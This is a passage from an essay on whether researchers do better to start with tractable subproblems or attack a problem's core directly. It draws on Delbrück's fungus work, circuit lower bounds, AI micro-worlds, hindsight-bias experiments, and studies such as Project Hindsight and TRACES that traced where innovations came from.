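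Hayes passes on a colleague's suggestion that the work stalled because the group had put its early effort into measuring the fungus's behaviour and neglected its genetics and biochemistry, so it produced many models without strong evidence for them. The genetics were also difficult, because a cross between two strains took months to produce offspring. Polaino, Villalobos-Escobedo and colleagues (2017), in *A Ras GTPase associated protein is involved in the phototropic and circadian*, identified one gene involved in the response to light about fifty years after other researchers had isolated the first mutants. Delbrück told the Caltech interviewer that the fungus's wide range might not depend on any simple law, because evolution could have added one mechanism after another for different levels of light, in which case studying a simple organism would not have led him to a simple principle.

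Hayes thought researchers on other organisms had not made a major breakthrough either, so the fungus may have been no worse a choice than the alternatives at the time. But in the 1980s, biologists worked out the main molecular steps of vision, largely by studying the retinas of cattle and frogs. Others made good progress on how the bacterium *E. coli* senses chemicals, which suggests that Delbrück was right to want a microorganism but chose the wrong one. *E. coli* was much easier to study genetically than the fungus.

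Accounts of Delbrück's life give his work on the fungus *Phycomyces* far less space than its share of his career. Hayes gives about fourteen pages to his sixteen years on phages and little more than three to his twenty-eight years on *Phycomyces*. When Delbrück won the Nobel Prize in 1969, a magazine article from Caltech described "a fairly direct line" from his early phage experiments to the double helix. By then he had spent as long on the fungus as on phages, but the fungus work had not led to the double helix. A reader using the article to judge whether choosing the simplest organism works would learn of one success, although Delbrück had tried the strategy at least twice.

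### Lower bounds for circuits

The P versus NP problem is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. "Quickly" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Most computer scientists think the answer is no, but nobody has proved it.

One way to prove that P ≠ NP would be to study circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates that turn *n* input bits into a yes or a no. If a computer can solve a problem quickly, the problem also has circuits whose size grows no faster than some power of *n*. It would therefore be enough to find one problem whose solutions can be checked quickly but whose circuits must grow faster than any power of *n*. Researchers could not do this for circuits in general, so they began with weaker kinds of circuit.

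Work on the limits of restricted circuits went very well in the 1980s. Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser, and independently Miklós Ajtai, proved that circuits with a fixed number of layers cannot compute parity (whether the number of 1s in the input is odd) unless their size grows faster than any power of the input length. Andrew Yao and Johan Håstad then showed that the growth must be exponential. In 1985 Alexander Razborov proved a similar bound for circuits without NOT gates on the clique problem, which asks whether a network contains a group of a given size whose members are all linked to each other. This result was especially exciting because a fast algorithm for the clique problem would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. By 1987 Razborov and Roman Smolensky had extended the results on layered circuits to circuits that also have gates testing whether the number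 of 1s is divisible by a fixed prime.

Then progress slowed. The methods did not work for circuits with gates that test for divisibility by 6 instead of by a prime. Razborov had already shown that circuits without NOT gates also need to be very large to decide whether everyone in a network can be paired off with someone they are linked to, which ordinary circuits can do easily. A bound for restricted circuits may therefore imply nothing about unrestricted ones.

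In 1994 Razborov and Steven Rudich explained a large part of the difficulty in a paper called *Natural Proofs*. They noticed that the known proofs about circuits with NOT gates had a common pattern. Each one found, at least implicitly, a property of functions that met three conditions:

- Functions that small circuits can compute never have the property.
- A reasonable share of all possible functions do have it.
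- A computer can check for it in a time that grows no faster than some power of the size of the function's full table of outputs, which has 2ⁿ entries.

In any small circuit with few layers, most of the inputs can be fixed so that the output no longer depends on the rest. This is impossible for parity, because changing any remaining input changes the answer. It is also impossible for almost all random functions. The property "no way of fixing most of the inputs makes the output constant" therefore separates parity from these circuits, and a computer can check for it by going through the function's truth table.

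But such a property also works as a test for randomness. Cryptographers believe that some small circuits, given a secret key, compute functions that nobody can tell apart from random ones without enormous computation. If a property met all three conditions for circuits in general, a codebreaker could use it to tell the two apart, because random functions would often have it and functions from small circuits never would. So if the cryptographers are right, no proof of this kind can show that a problem needs large general circuits. The 1980s proofs worked because the circuits they dealt with were too weak to compute functions that look random.

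Razborov and Rudich's result depends on an unproven assumption about cryptography, and it does not rule out other kinds of proof. In 2010 Ryan Williams avoided the barrier and proved a bound for layered circuits with gates that test divisibility by 6 or any other fixed number, although his hard problem came from a class much larger than NP. Still, the case shows that a method can produce a series of correct and increasingly strong theorems without being able to solve the central problem. Soares thinks interpretability research is making real progress but similarly worries that it may never reach its goal. Complexity theorists were lucky to have a theorem that explained why they were stuck. In most fields people stop working on a method, and nobody can say whether it had reached its limit or needed another ten years.

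### Micro-worlds

Around 1970 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who led artificial intelligence research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, encouraged their students to write programs for micro-worlds, tiny artificial settings that left out almost everything that makes real life complicated. They knew that most statements about a micro-world would be false of the real world, but hoped that researchers could develop ideas there and then move on to richer settings.

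The most famous micro-world was a simulated table of coloured blocks and pyramids. Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU, remarkable for its time, moved the blocks according to typed English instructions. It worked out what words such as "it" referred to, asked the user to clarify ambiguous instructions, and could explain its actions. Other programs interpreted line drawings of blocks or learnt from examples what an arch is.

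Researchers did not manage to extend these programs to ordinary life. In the 1979 edition of *What Computers Can't Do*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that they had been wrong to expect to. People do speak of the world of business or the world of the theatre, but they can understand these only because they already understand everyday life, which includes both. A micro-world is cut off from everyday life, so Dreyfus thought that combining micro-worlds would not produce it. He used ownership as an example. A user could tell SHRDLU which blocks he owned, and it would answer questions about them correctly, but it had only a label on each block. To understand ownership, it would have needed to know about buying, lending, stealing and much else that a table of blocks does not contain.

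In the terms of the streetlight dispute, Dreyfus objected that the simplification had removed the core. SHRDLU did well because Winograd could list every fact that might matter, whereas the hard part of everyday understanding is knowing which of countless facts matter now. Dreyfus may have been right, but the stall does not prove it. The computers of the time were also very weak. In a 1973 report to the British research council that funded such work, the mathematician James Lighthill put much of the blame on the number of possibilities a program had to search, which grew explosively with the problem's size. Winograd gave up the approach, and his 1986 book with Fernando Flores drew on some of the same philosophy as Dreyfus. Developers built the language models that now handle everyday requests by training neural networks on very large amounts of text, not by joining micro-worlds together.

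### Famous failures, useful leftovers and revivals

Some failed programmes are remembered. Einstein spent about thirty years looking for a unified theory of gravity and electromagnetism, and almost everyone who knows about his life knows that he did not find it. His search was much closer to a head-on programme than to a tractable-first one, so any list that cites Einstein in favour of working on the core should include it alongside general relativity. The failure is well known because Einstein was already famous, which fits the earlier guess that people remember failures by great scientists better than failures by ordinary laboratories.

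Programmes that stall can still leave something useful behind. Computer scientists still use the methods from the 1980s circuit proofs, for example to design algorithms that learn simple circuits from their inputs and outputs. David Waltz's procedure for interpreting drawings of blocks helped start a family of techniques for problems with many constraints, such as timetabling. Polaino and colleagues used mutants from the 1960s to find their gene. Before he worked on phages, Delbrück and two colleagues tried to learn about genes from the mutations that radiation causes. He later admitted that this work never revealed the chemical nature of genes and that the successful route had bypassed it. But their 1935 paper became the basis of a central chapter in Erwin Schrödinger's *What Is Life?*, which drew many physicists into biology. A historian who recorded only whether a programme reached its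 core would miss all of these results. Whether they should count depends on what the strategy was for. Better timetables are a real benefit, but they would not help someone who needed the original problem solved by a certain date.

Neural networks pose a different problem because they seemed to stall and then succeeded. Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early network that learns from examples, in the late 1950s. In a 1969 book, Minsky and Papert proved that simple perceptrons cannot learn certain basic distinctions. Research on networks shrank, though historians disagree about how much the book contributed. Interest returned after 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train networks with several layers, but it faded again in the 1990s. LeCun's complaint about theorists concerns this second decline. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky,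 Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a large network in an image-recognition contest. It was wrong on about 15% of the images, compared with 26% for the best competing system, and within a few years most of the field had switched to neural networks.

A list of stalled programmes made in 1975 or 2000 could reasonably have included neural networks. They recovered largely because of faster computers and much larger datasets, which nobody could have inferred from the networks' results in 1975. So "stalled" means stalled as of some date, and anyone who counts such programmes needs a rule for unfinished ones, including work on the fungus, which biologists still study, and on circuit lower bounds. People tell the story of neural networks because they came back, and there is no equally well-known list of the programmes that looked just as hopeless in 1975 and still do.

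The same caution applies to the three stalls, which were chosen to fit a point. Each is easy to find for a reason that most stalled programmes lack. Delbrück had won a Nobel Prize for other work, Razborov and Rudich proved a celebrated theorem about why the circuit methods were stuck, and micro-worlds had a prominent critic in a field that later became very important. These examples show that tractable-first programmes can make years of real progress and still stop short of the core, but not how often this happens, since three good examples would be easy to find whether it happened to one programme in ten or nine in ten.

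## How a solved subproblem comes to look like the real problem

A historian who had found every stalled programme would still have to decide whether each group had worked on the core of its problem or on a tractable part of it. This is fairly easy for failures, because nobody has much reason to reclassify the tractable part as the core. People still regard Winograd's toy blocks as a toy problem, for example. But if work on a subproblem led to a solution, the historian knows that it mattered and may struggle to see it as people did before the solution was found. Psychologists have been measuring a similar difficulty since the 1970s.

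### Judging the past when you know the ending

The classic experiments come from Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, published in 1975 and reprinted in 2003. Students in Israel read about 150 words on an obscure event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The passage gave reasons to expect either side to do well. There were only 12,000 Gurkhas, but they were brave and fought on ground that suited them, while the British commanders were used to fighting on plains. One group estimated the probability of a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement and a stalemate without one. Four other groups made the same estimates, but their passage had an extra sentence saying which outcome had happened. Each of these groups was given a different outcome, so three of the four were told a false one.

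Students who read an account without its ending gave a British victory over the Gurkhas a 34% chance, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. The estimates for a Gurkha victory were 21% without an ending and 38% among students who read that the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events and several groups of students. Reading that an outcome had happened raised its estimated probability in every comparison, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

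He also asked students to rate the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. One fact was that the British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who thought the British had won gave it 5.8, those who thought the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.1, and those who read no ending gave it 4.3. A historian who looks for the work that led to a discovery makes a similar judgement, because she rates early events by their relevance to an outcome she already knows.

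Learning an outcome can teach people something. Fischhoff accepted that someone who had seen several nearly identical wars would be right to change his estimate after hearing about another Gurkha victory. Likewise, a historian who finds out that a subproblem led to a solution has learnt something about the problem, but she would be wrong to assume that people could have known it beforehand.

Fischhoff's other two experiments tested that mistake directly. He gave 80 students an ending and asked them to answer as if they did not know it, but their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who did not know it. He then asked 94 students to guess how other students, who had not read any ending, had answered. Those who knew an ending guessed 8.7 points higher than those who did not. This second task resembles what a historian does when she says what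 scientists of the time would have expected.

Asking the scientists themselves does not avoid the problem. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their answers. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. A prizewinner may likewise sincerely but wrongly remember that she always knew which subproblem would matter.

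### Surprise at research results

Paul Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) found the same effect for scientific results in *On the psychology of experimental surprises*. Participants read how researchers had set up an experiment. Some then learned the result, while others considered it only as a possibility. Those who learned the result found it less surprising and thought it more likely to recur if someone repeated the experiment. The effect was smaller but still present when participants had to explain how the experiment could have had the opposite result.

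Warnings seem to be much less useful. Fischhoff (1976), in *The Perceived Informativeness of Factual Information*, used general-knowledge questions, such as whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur. People who saw the answers overestimated how well they would have done without them. Neither urging them to think more carefully nor explaining the bias and how to avoid it made an appreciable difference. Fischhoff suggested that people ask themselves whether they would have believed the opposite answer, though he had no evidence that this worked. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), he was no more hopeful about warnings, but thought that reconstructing how things looked at the time might help. A historian would therefore do better to read what people wrote before they knew the result than to rely on her own determination to be fair.

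### How well the experiments hold up

*Shared Visual Attention Reduces Hindsight Bias*, by Wu, Shimojo and colleagues, cites a 2004 meta-analysis of 252 effects from 95 studies that found an average hindsight effect of 0.39 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, about 65% of people who know the outcome rate it as more likely than the average person who does not.

Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, closely repeated two of the original experiments. They gave 890 people Fischhoff's task of answering as if they did not know the ending, and found an effect of 0.60. They repeated Slovic and Fischhoff's first experiment, on research results, with 608 people and found an effect of 0.40, almost exactly the meta-analysis average.

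Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the Fischhoff experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between those who knew the outcome and those who did not. When they pooled all their comparisons, the effect was only 0.12. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists another failed replication from 2024. Both studies looked at depressive symptoms, so they may share data. It is not clear why Chen and colleagues got such a different result.

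Evidence of hindsight bias about research results is mixed too. In *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*, Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023) gave people short descriptions of four psychological studies, including one on whether early exposure to television delays language. In two experiments, with 112 and 166 participants, they found little evidence that people who knew the results thought them less surprising or more likely to recur. They had asked everyone to explain how each study could have turned out differently, and suspected that this had removed the bias. It may have, but Slovic and Fischhoff had found that such explanations only weakened it. The experiments also split their participants into three groups, which made an effect size of 0.40 easy to miss.

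Blank, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) studied working researchers in *Does preregistration protect against hindsight bias?* Many psychologists preregister their studies, writing down their predictions and planned analyses before they see their data, partly to guard against hindsight bias. If this works, researchers who preregister should find their results less expected than those who do not. Among 351 people presenting posters at conferences, the correlation between preregistering and finding the results expected was −0.01, as Rubin reports in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*. Blank and colleagues concluded that psychologists had overestimated how general the bias is. However, their study is only an indirect test, because it did not compare what each researcher had expected with what they later remembered expecting.

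The evidence still supports a moderate effect when outsiders judge events or experiments whose results they know, but the effect may be weak or absent in some settings. None of these studies asked people which part of an unsolved problem was its core. A historian knows far more than a student who has read 150 words, which may protect her from the bias, but she has also had much longer to get used to the outcome. These experiments give her a reason to check her cases against early documents, but she can't use them to estimate how many cases she has probably got wrong.

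### Why a few wrong labels matter

Retrospective relabelling means calling a subproblem the core only after work on it has succeeded. This credits the head-on strategy with a success that belongs to the tractable-first one. People can also make the opposite mistake, because ten years of work on the core can look like a series of manageable steps once it is finished. Since people have little reason to relabel failures, either mistake changes the apparent success rates even if the record includes every programme.

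Take the imaginary science with 1,000 programmes again.

| | Tractable-first successes | Head-on successes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 45 of 900 (5%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| 15 tractable-first successes relabelled as head-on | 30 of 885 (3.4%) | 25 of 115 (21.7%) |
| 5 head-on successes relabelled as tractable-first | 50 of 905 (5.5%) | 5 of 95 (5.3%) |

If historians relabel 15 tractable-first successes as head-on, head-on work appears to succeed more than six times as often as tractable-first work, when it actually succeeds twice as often. If they instead relabel five head-on successes as tractable-first, the difference disappears. Relabeling five or ten famous cases is easily enough to mislead someone about which strategy works better, even if every failure is recorded.

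### Picking the chain afterwards

The chain of models behind ChatGPT shows how a success can make the work that led to it look planned. ChatGPT, GPT-3 and GPT-2 are all transformers, a type of neural network. Before transformers, researchers used recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time. They added attention, which let the network look back at the most useful earlier words, and later found that they could keep the attention and drop the recurrent part.

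The steps are real, but someone who traces them backwards finds one predecessor at each point, whereas researchers at the time had many possible next steps. In 2014 some were trying to give networks an external memory to read from and write to. In 2018 Google released BERT, a transformer that learned by filling in missing words instead of continuing a text, and for a while it attracted more interest than OpenAI's GPT. Fischhoff compared this kind of reasoning to solving a maze backwards, which hides the places where someone could have got lost on the way in. If researchers had four promising options at each of five steps, there were 1,024 possible routes. Some of the others might also have led to something like ChatGPT, but we can't learn how many by studying only the successful one. Tracing back many inventions instead of one wouldn't solve this, because it would still leave out the dead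 ends.

The chain also gives a misleading idea of what people were trying to do. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced this form of attention in a 2014 paper on machine translation, because existing networks did badly on long sentences. The inventors of the transformer were also mainly interested in translation. Both groups were working on tractable subproblems of translation, whereas people now credit them with helping to solve a different problem.

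Those who use the chain to defend incremental work argue that if the hard parts of alignment need insights far beyond our reach, and nobody knows the first step, researchers have to start with what they can do and keep checking whether the hard parts have come within reach. That is a reasonable case for trying many things, but it does not show that most of them should be easy, because the first step could just as well be a piece of theory that looks hopeless today.

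### Sharpening the insight afterwards

Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, drew a different lesson from history in *Intuitions about solving hard problems* (2022). He thought that hard scientific problems usually require compelling insights, and discussed Darwin, Einstein and Turing. He wanted people who propose alignment techniques to say which part of their idea is new or surprising enough to solve the problem even if it turns out to be hard. Researchers with a series of modest improvements would struggle to say.

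Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, replied that the standard was too strict. He expected that most great solutions had depended on an earlier idea that did not look like the right kind of thing. Such ideas were often clumsy or wrong, and scientists discarded them once they had served their purpose. He thought Ngo had applied a double standard by considering Darwin and Einstein after their theories had matured, but Turing before he had proved anything substantial. He feared that anyone who used Ngo's rule to choose projects would abandon many "productive mistakes" that could have led to a breakthrough.

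Ngo liked the objection but denied the double standard. He said he had meant Darwin's and Einstein's early insights, which needed months or years of further work (decades in Darwin's case). He mainly wanted researchers to distinguish between having an insight that might be big enough to solve alignment and having little traction but a direction that seems better than the alternatives. Shimi agreed with that distinction but still worried about hindsight, because an insight that looks clean and powerful to people who know the full theory may have been less compelling when someone first had it.

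Historians can check this for Darwin because his notebooks survive. In the autobiography he wrote in 1876, he recalled reading Thomas Malthus on population in 1838 and seeing at once that the struggle for existence would preserve favourable variations. His notebook for September 1838 does contain the idea. But in an essay drawing on the psychologist Howard Gruber's study of the notebooks, Stephen Jay Gould pointed out that Darwin showed no great excitement about it and wrote a longer passage the next day on the sexual curiosity of primates. This supports Shimi, because the idea seems to have become a turning point only gradually. But Darwin did have the central idea early, as Ngo claimed.

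Turing is a better example for Ngo. In 1936 he defined computation by analysing what a person does when calculating with pencil and paper. Alonzo Church had already proposed an equivalent definition, but the logician Kurt Gödel found it unsatisfactory. Only Turing's analysis persuaded him, and it did so as an account of calculation, regardless of what people later built with it. So some insights are compelling early on, but this has to be established case by case from what people wrote at the time.

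A third participant in the discussion of Ngo's post suggested a way to keep part of Ngo's idea. If someone claims a breakthrough that seems to have come from a lot of partial work, it is reasonable to ask for a compelling explanation of why it works, but that does not mean researchers should demand one before they choose a direction. Historical examples are much better suited to assessing claimed breakthroughs than to choosing directions, since their insights come from theories that worked.

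### Changing the question

A success can also change what people think the problem was. In 1687 Isaac Newton showed that a force that weakens with the square of distance could explain the orbits of the planets and much else. But many of his contemporaries wanted to know what produced the force. Followers of René Descartes thought that whirlpools of invisible matter carried the planets round, and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz objected to an attraction without a mechanism. In a note added to his book in 1713, Newton admitted that he had not found the cause of gravity and declined to guess. He thought it enough that gravity existed and followed the laws he had given.

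Physicists now usually say that Newton solved the problem of planetary motion. A follower of Descartes in 1690 could have said that Newton had solved the tractable part of it. Both descriptions are fair, but later physicists came to expect less from an explanation than the Cartesians had. Shimi made a similar point about Galileo, who changed what people meant by rest and motion so that they fitted a moving Earth. Shimi suggested that opponents at the time would have seen this as changing the rules. Since textbook authors leave out abandoned questions, as Kuhn observed, a student may never learn that the rules changed.

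Changing the question was good for physics. Newton's laws were extremely useful even though they didn't explain what caused gravity, and physicists could stop asking about the cause without doing any harm. It would be more dangerous in alignment, because an unsolved part of the problem could still cause a disaster after researchers decided it was not a good scientific question.

### Looking for dated statements

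One way to guard against all of these mistakes is to check whether anyone called the subproblem the core of the real problem before it was solved. A historian would have to rely on letters, lectures, papers or grant applications from that time, and ignore memoirs and prize speeches. If she found such a statement, she could reasonably call the work head-on. If she searched thoroughly and found only descriptions of the subproblem as a convenient first step, she should call the work tractable-first, however important it later became.

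The answer can depend on which subproblem she means. For ChatGPT, she would probably find nobody in 2014 who described attention as the core of building a general assistant. But in 2006 Marcus Hutter had started a prize for compressing part of Wikipedia, on the grounds that compressing text well requires intelligence. Good compression depends on good prediction, so Hutter had already put something very close to GPT's training task near the centre of AI.

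In January 1680, Robert Hooke wrote to Newton that it remained to find the curve a body would follow under a central attraction. He hoped Newton would also suggest a physical reason for the inverse-square law of gravity. Newton solved the first problem and left the second open. The letter shows that Hooke had already posed the mathematical problem before later physicists promoted it, but also that Newton did only part of what Hooke asked.

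### The Wright brothers' lecture

The invention of the aeroplane seems to pass the test clearly. In a lecture to engineers in Chicago on 18 September 1901, Wilbur Wright divided the difficulties of flight into three groups: the wings, the engine and its propulsion, and balancing and steering the machine in the air. He thought people had already partly solved the first two. Once they could balance and steer, he said, the age of flying machines would have arrived, "for all other difficulties are of minor importance". He and his brother Orville made their first powered flights more than two years later, in December 1903.

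Balance and steering were also tractable. The Wrights could practise with kites and gliders, which were cheap and needed no engine, and quickly see whether their controls worked. Both sides of the streetlight dispute could therefore cite the Wrights as support, since the brothers worked on what they considered the core problem but did so by finding a simpler setting where they could make measurable progress.

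Wright was partly wrong about the rest. The brothers' 1901 glider had produced much less lift than they expected, and in the months after the lecture they built a wind tunnel and tested many small wings. They also had to work out for themselves how to design an efficient propeller. So his statement shows what he believed before the brothers succeeded, but not that he had judged the whole problem correctly.

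Choosing this lecture also introduces some survivorship bias. People read it today because the Wrights flew. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, put great effort into a light and powerful engine, but his full-sized aircraft crashed on both launch attempts, the second nine days before the Wrights' success. If ten inventors had each named a different difficulty as the core of the problem, one might well have been right by luck. A historian should therefore collect statements from everyone who was working on the problem, and note how far they agreed, before crediting the winner with foresight.

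Some problems may not have a single core. Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about AI, argued in reply to Ngo that alignment is an engineering task, and that engineers usually solve hard problems by improving and combining many parts. He gave spaceflight as an example, and thought it would be a mistake to ask which part solved the hard problem. A historian who applied the test to such a case would find many dated statements naming different parts, and should record the disagreement instead of choosing one part. But flight was also an engineering problem, and at least one inventor thought it had a core.

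### Did biologists answer the question about life?

Vitalists believed that physics and chemistry could not fully explain living things. Almost no biologist believes this now, but philosophers disagree about why. In 1996 Daniel Dennett used vitalism to attack David Chalmers's distinction between the easy problems of consciousness, such as how the brain processes information, and the hard problem of why there is any experience at all. Dennett imagined a vitalist who accepts that biologists can explain reproduction, growth and self-repair but insists that they have not addressed the hard problem of what life itself is. Dennett thought this vitalist was mistaken, because nothing is left to explain once biologists have explained everything living things do.

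Chalmers replied in 1997 that real vitalists had asked a different question. They doubted that a merely physical system could grow, adapt and reproduce. In his view, biologists answered their question by showing how it could, and the vitalists gave up. Dennett held that someone could still have insisted that the core of the problem was untouched, and that the right response would have been to drop that person's question rather than answer it.

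Texts written at the time can help here too. In 1891 the embryologist Hans Driesch separated the two cells of a young sea urchin embryo and found that each could grow into a complete, smaller larva. He later argued that no machine could do this, because half a machine does not rebuild itself into a whole one, and that a non-physical factor must be guiding development. Driesch wanted to explain something that embryos do, as Chalmers would expect, and biologists have since largely explained it through genes and signals between cells, although this was not the answer he expected. Driesch's example doesn't show what other vitalists thought, and a historian would have to read many more to find out whether any resembled the one Dennett made up.

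## What happens when research is followed forward instead of traced back

A historian who can check her labels against dated statements still has to choose a starting point. Backward tracing means starting from a known success and looking for the earlier work that led to it. Forward tracing means starting from a set of efforts fixed at an early date and recording how each one ended. Researchers have done large studies of both kinds, mostly because they disagreed about the value of research with no practical aim. None compared tractable-first with head-on work, but they show how much the answer can depend on the starting point, and how far two teams can disagree even when both trace backwards.

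### Twenty weapons systems

In the mid-1960s the US Defense Department set up Project Hindsight to find out whether the research it paid for had led to better weapons. The project's director, Raymond Isenson, described its methods in the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969). Teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 systems, including missiles, torpedoes, sea mines, a howitzer, a radar and a transport aircraft. The organisers wanted a fair spread of equipment and, where possible, chose systems with a predecessor that had done much the same job.

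Each team first looked for science or technology in the new system that the old one had lacked. They asked the engineers who used it where they had got it, then asked that source the same question, and so on back to the originator. They counted "events", in each of which someone had a new idea and then examined or tested it. The teams documented 710 events, counting only work done after 1945. They had about three months for each system, and Isenson thought a fuller search might have found two or three times as many events.

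He had good reason to work backwards. Scientists often do not know how others later use their results, so a survey that began with the scientists would have missed many uses.

In 1967 Chalmers Sherwin and Isenson summarised the results in the journal *Science*. They classed 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. Only 0.3%, or about two of the 710, came from undirected science, which meant mostly small university projects outside any larger programme run by an agency with a practical mission. They counted basic research as directed if it was done to solve an assigned problem. Nearly 95% of the events began with a recognised defence need.

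### Five civilian innovations

Hindsight provoked indignant letters to *Science*, and the National Science Foundation, which funds a lot of undirected research, commissioned its own study from researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) traced five innovations: magnetic ferrites (materials used in early computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation, a technique for studying unstable molecules by trapping them in a frozen gas.

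TRACES sorted events into non-mission research (done for the sake of knowledge), mission-oriented research (done with a particular application in mind) and development. It set no limit on how far back it looked and followed some lines of work to the 1850s. Its history of ferrites, for example, runs from crystal chemistry in 1895 to the first commercial computer memories in the early 1950s. About 70% of events were non-mission research, 20% were mission-oriented research and 10% were development.

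### Why similar methods gave opposite results

The critics usually blamed Hindsight's short time limit, which was certainly a problem. The Hindsight teams found that directed basic research took about nine years to reach a weapon, while some undirected research took twenty or more. But the HOUND DOG missile, one of the 20 systems, went into development in 1956, only eleven years after the teams' starting date. Isenson himself thought it unlikely that anyone could have invented the transistor without knowing wave mechanics, which physicists had worked out in the 1920s.

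The TRACES figures show roughly how much the limit matters. Twenty years before an innovation, about 70% of its non-mission events and 38% of its mission-oriented events had already happened. Ten years before, the figures were 85% and 62%. Assuming all the development work came in the last ten years, if TRACES had ignored everything before that, 100 events would have shrunk as follows.

| | No limit | Last 20 years | Last 10 years |
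|---|---|---|---|
| Non-mission research | 70 | 21 | 10.5 |
| Mission-oriented research | 20 | 12.4 | 7.6 |
| Development | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Non-mission share | 70% | 48% | 37% |

So a shorter period would have cut the share credited to non-mission research by about half, leaving it still far above 0.3%. Most of the gap must have come from the choice of cases and the definition of an event.

The Hindsight teams studied improvements to existing kinds of weapon and counted only what was new since the previous model. This excluded anything both models relied on, including most of physics. Sherwin and Isenson acknowledged that they had not analysed this common base. They thought undirected science mainly reaches engineers in condensed form, through general theories, handbooks and university courses, and they did not dispute its value over fifty years or more. The TRACES researchers chose new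 kinds of invention, which had no earlier model to subtract. They also stopped tracing at the first working version, which left out the years of engineering that usually follow.

The two studies also classified research differently. The Hindsight teams had detailed written definitions, whereas each TRACES team had a lot of freedom to decide what counted as non-mission research. A Hindsight team would have classed as technology some work that a TRACES team could have called non-mission research, such as developing a new material. Both sponsors had an interest in the outcome. The Defense Department cared about producing weapons efficiently, and the foundation needed to justify paying for non-mission research. A sentence in a draft of the Hindsight results called the contribution of recent undirected science very small. It worried officials at the foundation and elsewhere in the government,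 and the Defense Department rewrote it.

Kreilkamp, a philosopher who worked at the foundation, objected that the Hindsight teams gave every event the same weight, so the transistor counted for no more than a minor improvement to a fuse. Isenson accepted that equal weights made sense only within a single weapon system, where each of a hundred or more events added a little. Critics have also pointed out that people forget where ideas came from. The investigators used archives as well as interviews, which helps, but they still asked hundreds of engineers to recall events up to 25 years old, by which time everyone knew which ideas had worked.

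The historian Edwin Layton thought many of the angry letters missed the point. He noted that in some TRACES cases, mission-oriented work had prompted non-mission research that then proved crucial to the innovation. If so, it is hard to say what share belongs to each, just as it is hard to say whether the Wright brothers' gliders were tractable-first or head-on. A historian who has to put every event in one class will miss how one kind of work led to the other.

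### What the Hindsight teams could see of failure

Isenson's study included some failures as well as successes, because failed projects turned up in the traces. The NAVAHO missile never entered service, mainly because ballistic missiles overtook it. But when the teams investigated modern missiles, aircraft and nuclear submarines, their traces almost always led back to it. Engineers had developed guidance systems, airborne digital computers and liquid-fuel rocket engines for NAVAHO, and others used them later. The Army's DART anti-tank missile never went into production either, but the need to make it cheaply led to an inexpensive gyroscope that contributed to a later missile. Isenson concluded that the military should sometimes build advanced prototypes without planning to produce them, to give researchers a demanding goal.

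That may be good advice, but backward tracing finds a failed project only if someone later used part of it. A cancelled missile that contributed nothing to the 20 systems could not appear in their records. To know whether ambitious prototypes are worth their cost, the Defense Department would have needed a list of all the missiles it had cancelled.

The final Hindsight report contains a similar lesson about scientists who disagreed with their colleagues. In a sample of important scientific events, the teams found that the researcher's peers had known about the approach and doubted it. In each case the researcher had left the group and found money elsewhere. Isenson took this as a reason to have many independent funders. But researchers who left to pursue an idea that turned out to be wrong would not be in the sample, just as failed firms are missing from the business books that Denrell criticised.

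The Hindsight teams did compare their successes with total spending when they looked at who had funded the work. The Defense Department had spent about $10 billion on science and technology between 1945 and 1963, while industry and other agencies had spent $6 billion or $7 billion. The department had therefore paid for about 60% of the research, but it had directly funded about 85% of the events. It funded three or four times as many events per dollar as the others, as one would expect when all the successes are weapons, whereas a study of kitchen appliances would presumably have favoured industry. To judge the 0.3% for undirected science, we would likewise need to know its share of the spending.

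### Tracing medical advances back

The argument soon spread to medicine. *Is the use of sentient animals in basic research justifiable?* (Greek and Greek, 2010), which argues against such use, connects the present emphasis on basic medical research with the dispute over Hindsight. In 1976 Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps published a defence of basic research that people still cite. They asked doctors to name the most important recent advances in treating heart and lung disease and then, with many consultants, identified 529 key papers that had made the top ten advances possible. About 40% of the papers were not clinically oriented, meaning their authors had shown no interest in a medical problem at the time.

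In 2003, Jonathan Grant, Liz Green and Barbara Mason tried to repeat Comroe and Dripps's study and concluded that it could not be repeated. Comroe and Dripps had relied on experts to judge which papers were essential, and other experts might have chosen differently. Grant and his colleagues instead started from advances in the intensive care of newborn babies and worked back through cited papers. By this method, between 2% and 21% of the research was basic.

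The lower figures are easier to check, but they do not show that the true share in the original study was lower than 40%. Newborn care is a different field from heart surgery, and "basic" is not quite the same as "not clinically oriented". Citations are also biased, because doctors tend to cite recent clinical papers and rarely cite the chemistry or physics they learnt as students. Sherwin and Isenson had recognised the same difficulty with textbooks. Still, a figure that can fall from 40% to 2% when the method changes is weak support for any research policy.

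The expert method is also open to hindsight bias, because Comroe and Dripps's consultants, like Fischhoff's students, already knew the outcome when they judged which early papers mattered.

### A hundred and one promises

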